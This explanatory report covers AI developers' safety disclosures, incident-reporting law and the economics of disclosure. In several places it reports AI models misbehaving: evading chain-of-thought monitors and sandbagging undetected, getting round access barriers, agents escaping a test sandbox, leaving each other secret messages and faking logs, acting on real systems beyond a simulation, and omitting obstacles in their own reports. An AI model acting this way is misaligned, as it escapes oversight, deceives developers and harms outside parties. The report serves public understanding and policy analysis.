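# Are AI companies penalised for publishing safety test results and jailbreak findings, and what does that do to public information about AI risk?

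## What do AI companies publish about the failures of their own models?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test each model for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour before release, and publish part of what they find. Most of it takes four forms: a long document that accompanies each new model, scores for how well the model resists attempts to get round its safeguards, reports on specific incidents, and a standing policy that lists the dangers the company will test for. California and the European Union now require some of this by law, though the companies still choose most of the contents.

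Outsiders can test a released model, but mostly only with the access that customers have. They rarely see the model without its safeguards, the logs of how staff use it inside the company, or the tests the company ran but didn't publish. Public knowledge of how these models fail therefore depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. This raises the questions of whether disclosure itself harms a company and whether any such harm reduces what the public knows.

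A penalty for transparency is the loss a company suffers because it disclosed a failure, beyond what it would have lost from the same failure without disclosing it. If a model leaks customers' files, its developer will probably lose business however the news gets out, so only the additional loss from disclosing the leak counts. Disclosure here means telling the public, a regulator or another company, and a developer can do any one of these without the other two.

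### System cards

A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. The developer's staff write it, often with contributions from outside testers. Researchers, journalists, business customers and officials read the card itself or summaries by the few people who read every card in full. Anthropic's system cards are now more than 200 pages long.

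The core of a card is its safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covers the model's safeguards, its honesty and its conduct when it uses software tools. It also has a long assessment of misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of unintended goals or actions. This assessment covers flattery of users, the ability to sabotage work, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

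Companies' safety documents follow no common template, and they vary widely in length and detail. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what seven companies had published. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 122 pages and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17. Meta stated that it had tested Llama 4 for help with weapons and cyberattacks but gave no numbers. DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model contained no safety evaluations, and the institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3. Newer models have replaced all of these.

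Omissions inside a long card are harder to spot. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies tend to publish their risk tests but with too little detail on method for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model can score well because it has already seen the questions, so even a good result may be hard to interpret.

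### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, alongside what was then its most capable public model. The card opens with seven summary findings, then covers training data, use of the model inside OpenAI, harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and alignment. It also includes results from outside testers, among them the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation Apollo Research and Gray Swan, which builds tools that test AI systems by attacking them.

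Most of the comparisons favour Astra over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the less flattering results comes from a test in simulated workplaces, where the model should respect barriers such as "access denied" errors. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra looked for a way round the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI adds that the test mostly involves low stakes and leaves out control measures that would plausibly stop many of the attempts.

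Another finding is a step backwards for monitoring. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. OpenAI included this among the seven findings at the front, with the caveat that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

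A card can also change after publication. Within four weeks of publishing Astra's card, OpenAI corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, withdrew a comparison chart that it considered confusing, and added a warning that a test with no observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The series continued to include bad news with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards at length, covers its headline findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). He writes that the new models were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work. Their resistance to jailbreaks had also declined, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse in response. Mowshowitz thought it good that the company had reported the decline plainly.

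### Jailbreak scores and bug bounties

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Developers usually publish their jailbreak scores in the system card. The scores are most useful to security researchers and business customers, but they depend heavily on how the developer built the test.

OpenAI used two test designs for Astra. In the first, other AI models wrote a fixed set of attacks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the score is the share that Astra refused. Half the attacks came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar ones. OpenAI points out that it aimed the set at its earlier models, so they score badly largely because of how the set was built. Comparing Astra's score with theirs is therefore weak evidence of how the models differ in ordinary use.

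In the second design, the attacker holds a conversation with the model, reads its answers and adjusts. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is a much harsher measure. If a model fails 1% of the time and attempts are independent, it withstands 15 attempts with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%, so it fails about 14% of the time. If a developer publishes only the single-attempt figure, the figure is true but will reassure people more than it should.

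Companies generally leave out the successful attacks themselves because people could use a working jailbreak to do harm. Without seeing the attacks, readers cannot judge how hard the test was.

Outsiders find jailbreaks too, and some developers run bug bounties, programmes that pay them for reporting flaws. The company receives the reports and decides whether to disclose them, so the public may learn only that a bounty exists. Companies also differ in how much they disclose about the programmes themselves. The bug bounty was one of only two items in their index on which Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not.

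### Incident reports and safety frameworks

An incident is an event in which a model caused harm or crossed a limit that its developer had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. After an incident, the developer may write a report on what the model did, what made that possible and what the company has changed since. Other developers and security staff read these reports to learn how the failure happened, while officials and journalists read them to learn what harm it caused.

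The best-known case of 2026 is the Hugging Face incident, named after the model-hosting company involved, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which then shaped the Astra card. OpenAI built a new test around very hard hacking exercises, with forbidden shortcuts planted nearby. Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcuts in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra did so in none. In an update before Astra's release, OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the original incident. This claim rests on the company's own retrospective testing, which outsiders have to take largely on trust.

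A company can report only the incidents it has found, so one that never looks will appear to have the best record. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had reached real companies' machines after being told they were in a simulation. The earliest incident had happened about five months before Anthropic discovered it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* rightly concludes that the number of known incidents depends on who audits. It adds that almost no other company publishes how many runs it searched. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the rate of incidents.

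The last kind of document, the safety framework, comes before any failure. It is a company's published policy on which dangers it will test for, what level of ability counts as a threshold, and what safeguards must be in place once a model reaches it. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The main readers are policymakers and safety researchers, who can check a later card against the framework. For example, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, OpenAI then had to apply safeguards even to its own staff's use of the model.

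Incidents can change these ratings. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", and gave the recent incident disclosures as the reason.

An AI company's safety framework can set a threshold without stating what test score would cross it. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a result crosses them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its newest model fell short of the next biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have crossed it.

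### Results before and after safeguards

Any of these figures can describe a model with its protections or without them, and the results can differ widely. Developers train the model itself to refuse some requests, and they add classifiers (separate programs that screen what goes in and out), monitoring and standing instructions around it. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, for organisations that apply for access. A hacking score for "the model" would mean little unless readers knew which of the two the testers had used.

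The Astra card, for example, gives both figures. OpenAI had several models work in simulated email, browsing and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
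| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Ordinary users get the policy by default, so the "with" columns are closer to their experience. But publishing only those columns would hide how much Sol's good conduct with money depended on a page of instructions. Publishing only the "without" columns would make Sol look more than twice as error-prone as the product people used. A safeguard may not help everywhere. Astra's rate in the last row did not fall with the policy, though a difference that small may be noise.

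In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models, all since superseded, on chemistry questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o would have looked the same on a knowledge test alone, since both got 70–75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied half the time and o1 less than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied less than 15% of the time, but it got only 45% of the questions right. It would have scored level with o1 if only refusals were tested, although o1 would be more dangerous if someone stole it or removed its safeguards.

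According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI had at the time published test results for o1 from both before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic had published only the "before" results for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Google only the "after" results for Gemini 1.5. Bowen and colleagues had no access to any model without its safeguards, so they had to use a stand-in for the first half of their own experiment.

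"Before" can also mean different things, so two companies could each publish a "before" figure without measuring the same thing. Bowen and colleagues use it to mean a model with no safety measures. OpenAI's jailbreak scores for Astra leave out the production safeguards but keep the refusal training.

### Who hears of a failure

Public disclosures are the only kind that everyone can use, and companies edit them most heavily because rivals, litigants and attackers also read them.

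Governments can get more information than the public, and get it sooner. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the June launch, and at the government's request began with a limited preview for a small group of partners. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to go further and test models under strict security before any safeguards are added. Findings from such tests need not be published. The UK institute's results on Astra are public because OpenAI included them in its system card.

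Other developers need different information again. To check whether its own model has the same weakness, a company may need the exact attack or misconfiguration, which nobody should publish. Developers can share these details privately, and then neither the public nor a regulator need ever learn of them.

Public disclosures sometimes reach audiences beyond regulators, including other AI companies. Anthropic began the review that found its own incidents only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed its incidents. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, Anthropic might have had no reason to look.

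## Which of these disclosures does the law require?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they tested it for catastrophic risk. New York will require nearly the same from January 2027. Companies can choose whether to publish most of the rest of a system card, including many of the jailbreak scores and error rates.

Different rules apply to incidents. A developer may have to report a serious incident to a government, which usually keeps the report confidential. The US state laws define a serious incident very narrowly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no case of a model breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the definition, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases.

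### What developers must publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

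A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can contain little more than a release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

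"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
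- a model evading the control of its developer or user

In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, SB 53's disclosure requirement covers the tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not the chapters on health advice and factual errors. Even the required disclosures can be brief, because the law requires only summaries. A developer need not give results both with and without safeguards, or describe its method well enough for outsiders to repeat a test. It may also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

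The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The fines apply only to large developers, although smaller ones also have duties under the Act.

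Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with that of California's law, or else veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise took much of the Californian text. Hochul signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

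The publication duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. The fines are higher for repeat offenders, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so the duties may grow.

### Which incidents developers must report

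Both state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
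- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can qualify before anyone is harmed. This reflects another late amendment listed in the Assembly analysis, in which legislators limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

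The EU AI Act and a US securities rule require reports in different circumstances. Of the four rules, only the securities rule makes the report public.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | No. Anonymised yearly report to the legislature and governor from 2027 |
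| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No. Anonymised yearly report to the legislature and governor from 2028 |
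| EU AI Act (in force) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of incident | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| US securities rule (in force) | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors, through a public filing | No set amount | Yes |

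Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Fischer and Presta report that it also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition of an incident.

These deadlines start only after the company learns of an incident. Anthropic took about five months to discover its earliest break-in, and even a 72-hour deadline would not have started during that time. The laws set no fine for failing to look for incidents. The securities deadline starts even later, when the company concludes that the incident is material.

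In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply does. It gives them two days to make a first report after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and 15 after other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The maximum fine, which would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, is far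 higher than in either US state.

The securities rule exists to inform investors, and it applies to any company with publicly traded shares, which has included Anthropic since November 2026. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that the filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances. A company may have no clear duty to tell the public about an alarming test result that involves no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

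All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, but most of the reported AI break-ins did not expose personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its product.

### How the rules applied to the Hugging Face breach

Under these definitions, California did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the law is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

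The main reason is that the breach did not kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which left only the category for deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is weaker than the first. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. After the hearing, the research non-profit METR published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That could count as deceiving OpenAI to get round its monitoring. The state would still have to conclude that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law sets no standard for deciding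 that.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 at the time but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach.

Nobody outside the state government can easily check how well the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because incident reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027, the public cannot tell whether the state has received any reports.

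In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it led to none of the listed harms. Under the Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable, though similar incidents in future may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act altogether, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

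The two outcomes therefore differ largely because the EU's definition is broader and its guidance specifically mentions cybersecurity. The uncertainty may also have encouraged OpenAI to report, given the size of the possible fine. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company.

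Reporting a failure to the AI Office doesn't guarantee that anyone else learns from it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The public learned of the recent incidents from other sources: AI companies' voluntary disclosures, independent researchers, the firms that the agents had hacked, and government testers.

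### What US federal agencies recommend

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that would cover many more incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten practices, from limiting what agents can access to preserving evidence after an incident. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

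The agencies use the current administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. They define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. If a person uses a jailbreak to make a model misbehave, that is therefore not primarily a control incident.

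An incident can meet the definition without causing death, injury or financial loss, and without affecting anyone outside the company. It can occur during training or testing as well as ordinary use. The Hugging Face breach clearly meets the definition, since OpenAI had told its agents to hack within a test but not to leave it.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies the definition to a less dramatic case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Models filed 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident, but it falls far short of what California or New York would require a company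 to report.

The agencies count an event as a near miss only if it presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. For example, engineers might notice that a supposedly sealed test environment has an open internet connection before any agent has used it. Other developers could learn from the mistake even though it caused no harm. The guidance creates channels for sharing such cases with the three agencies. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses too.

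In their guidance, the agencies ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and leave a common scale to future work, so two companies could rate the same event differently. The White House has separately demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but these practices remain voluntary.

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make reporting compulsory. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department would then have to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation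 with developers, so the bill's text alone doesn't settle whether a case like Hugging Face would have to be reported.

### How the law protects companies that report

The state laws and the EU Act keep incident reports largely out of public view but do little to stop authorities from using a report against the company that filed it.

California exempts incident reports and summaries of risk from a company's internal use of its models from public-records requests, so journalists and rival companies can't obtain them that way. State officials may still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering risks such as the loss of trade secrets. SB 53 has no clause limiting the use of a report as evidence, so the attorney general, who alone can seek fines under the Act, could use a company's own report to help show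 that it had broken its safety framework.

New York keeps reports slightly more confidential, because they stay exempt from public-records requests even after the Department of Financial Services passes them to another government body. But the department must also consider sending reports to the attorney general, who enforces the Act. Private citizens can't sue over violations of the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws, and the Act doesn't stop them from using a report as evidence if they obtain it through a lawsuit.

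The EU AI Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential, but it does not give the reporting company immunity. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation in response. Disclosures under the securities rule are public, because the rule's purpose is to inform investors. The October guidance cannot grant immunity, because the agencies that wrote it have no power to change who may sue or prosecute a company.

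SB 53 gives employees more protection than it gives their employers. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

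The lack of limits on using reports as evidence matters most for the detailed reports that other developers would find most useful. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. GovAI suggests testing a safe harbour that would shield companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

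## Why might a company that discloses do worse than one that stays silent?

A company that publishes bad test results can do worse than a silent rival when outsiders can't tell whether the rival is withholding results of its own. If they knew it was, they would assume the worst, and silence would bring no advantage.

A legal duty to disclose may not solve the problem, because a company can avoid having bad results to disclose by not running the test. Economists have studied how companies decide whether to test and disclose since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary products and pollution. In their models, a company does both only if that costs it less, on average, than hiding the results or not testing.

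### Why silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but may say as little as it likes. If it says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If it says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

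Suppose ten AI developers have each run the same jailbreak test, and customers know this. The developer with the best score publishes it. Customers then think less of the other nine, so the best of those gains by publishing too, and so on until only the worst is left. Customers can infer its score from its silence, so it loses the same amount whether it publishes or not, and there is no penalty for transparency in this case. Economists call this argument "unravelling".

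Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing and could even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits would give buyers too much irrelevant material. But he warned that the argument fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat his policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. This requires that the buyer can check each fact and the claim that there is nothing more to tell. Milgrom acknowledged that the second requirement is extreme.

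Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported, but never learns how much worse they are. Most readers of a 200-page system card are in a similar position, since they see only the summary. AI companies don't always highlight the most favourable facts, though. OpenAI put Astra's ability to evade monitoring at the front of its card.

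### How silence can pay after all

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers often withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's future earnings. One answer, which many later models build on, is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

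*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies this idea to companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Customers see what a company publishes, but they can't tell whether a silent company has run a test. A company with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average harm from a company's product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that three-quarters of companies have tested. In the model, tested companies with results below 67 publish them, and all other companies stay silent. Half of the silent companies have never tested, and the average harm from their products is 50. The other half are hiding results between 67 and 100, which average 83. The average for all silent companies is therefore 67, and customers assume that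 figure for each of them.

A company with a result of 90 gains from silence because customers assume its result is 67. An untested company loses because customers suspect it of hiding a result. It would like to prove it has none, but Polinsky and Shavell assume no private auditor could certify this.

Silence becomes less attractive as more companies test. If 96% of companies had tested, only those with results above 83 would stay silent. If all had tested and customers knew it, the unravelling would be complete. Customers can also learn whether a particular company has tested. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that a company withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has information.

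If a system card omits a test that the developer's safety framework promised, readers have reason to be suspicious. Developers make no such promise about most incidents, so one that reports none may have found none, hidden some or never looked.

Silence is also hard to interpret when disclosure itself can hurt a company, a case that *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) examines. An AI company that describes a jailbreak in detail may help attackers, and one that explains how it caught a failure may help competitors. Even a company with good results may therefore have reasons to say little.

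Buyers also have to know that a risk exists before they can treat a company's silence about it as a bad sign. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a single seller, some of whose customers don't know that the product could have a certain defect. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose. This may apply especially to misalignment, because a customer who has never considered that an AI model might deliberately underperform on a test won't wonder why a company says nothing about it.

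### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

When disclosure is optional, a company can publish good results and hide bad ones, so running a test carries little risk. A duty to disclose removes the option to hide bad results, which makes the test less valuable to the company.

Polinsky and Shavell also point out that if companies obey the duty, customers can believe that a silent company has no results. In the example above, customers would assume that an untested product does 50 of harm, rather than the 67 they assumed before. Not testing therefore hurts the company less than it did. For both reasons, fewer companies test. Some still do, because a company that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price.

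Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes the companies that still test publish their bad results. More companies test when disclosure is voluntary, and those with good results publish them. Polinsky and Shavell's case for voluntary disclosure rests entirely on these additional good results, so it offers little to someone who wants to know how products fail. But they don't consider that a company might find a flaw and quietly fix it, which would be another benefit of more testing.

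An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to compulsory disclosure. It concluded that people spend too much on gathering information when disclosure is optional, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. The two papers agree that a duty to disclose reduces testing but differ on whether that is bad for society. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies Shavell's result. If sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate, compulsory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome, and optional disclosure can do better under certain conditions. AI developers probably do know more beforehand, since they work with a model for months before its formal safety tests.

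The government could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would work if regulators knew exactly which tests to require, but regulators usually don't. US rules, for example, make bicycle manufacturers test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. SB 53 likewise leaves AI developers to design most of their own tests.

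Liability can also change the result. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk, so in the basic model it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. If customers can prevent some of the harm by taking care, and lose their right to compensation when they don't, the company gains by warning them. But no AI company could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

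### Why lighter penalties for self-reporting can help

A regulator can get companies to report violations without letting them off. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to set the penalty. Let *s* be the penalty for a violation that the authority discovers, *p* the chance that it does, and *r* the penalty for a violation that the offender reports. The offender will report if

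*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the penalty is 250 and the chance of discovery is 0.2, an offender that stays silent expects to lose 50, so it will report if the penalty after reporting, *r*, is 50 or less. Setting *r* at exactly 50 leaves deterrence unchanged, because anyone considering the violation still expects to lose 50. The authority also saves the expense of investigating those who come forward.

The reduction in penalty for disclosing a violation has to be larger when discovery is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell observed that actual discounts were often modest even when offenders had a good chance of escaping. They suggested that some people might stay silent despite a fair discount because they underestimate the penalty or the chance of discovery, don't know that they have broken a rule, or know that their own violation is unusually hard to detect.

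This model assumes that offenders know what they have done. A company that first has to investigate itself faces a different problem. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) illustrates it with the case of the Coors Brewing Company. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations the regulator would never otherwise have known about.

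Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary fines lead companies to investigate too little. Suppose a leak causes harm valued at 100. The regulator has a 50% chance of discovering it if the company has audited itself, because the audit leaves evidence, but only a 25% chance if it hasn't. With a fine of 200, a company that has audited itself expects to pay 100, so it will repair the leak if the repair costs less than 100, as society would want.

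But a company that never audits expects to pay only 50. If the repair would cost 60, the company saves money by not auditing, even though the repair is worth making. If the repair would cost more than 100, it isn't worth making, so the audit doubles the expected fine to 100 without leading to a repair.

Ideally, Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine companies more if they haven't investigated. In this example, a fine of 400 for unaudited companies would make a company's expected payment 100 whether or not it had investigated. But regulators can rarely see how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose basing the fine on things regulators can see, such as how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it and what it did to correct it. An AI developer can make some of its effort visible, as Anthropic did when it published the number of test runs it had searched for incidents.

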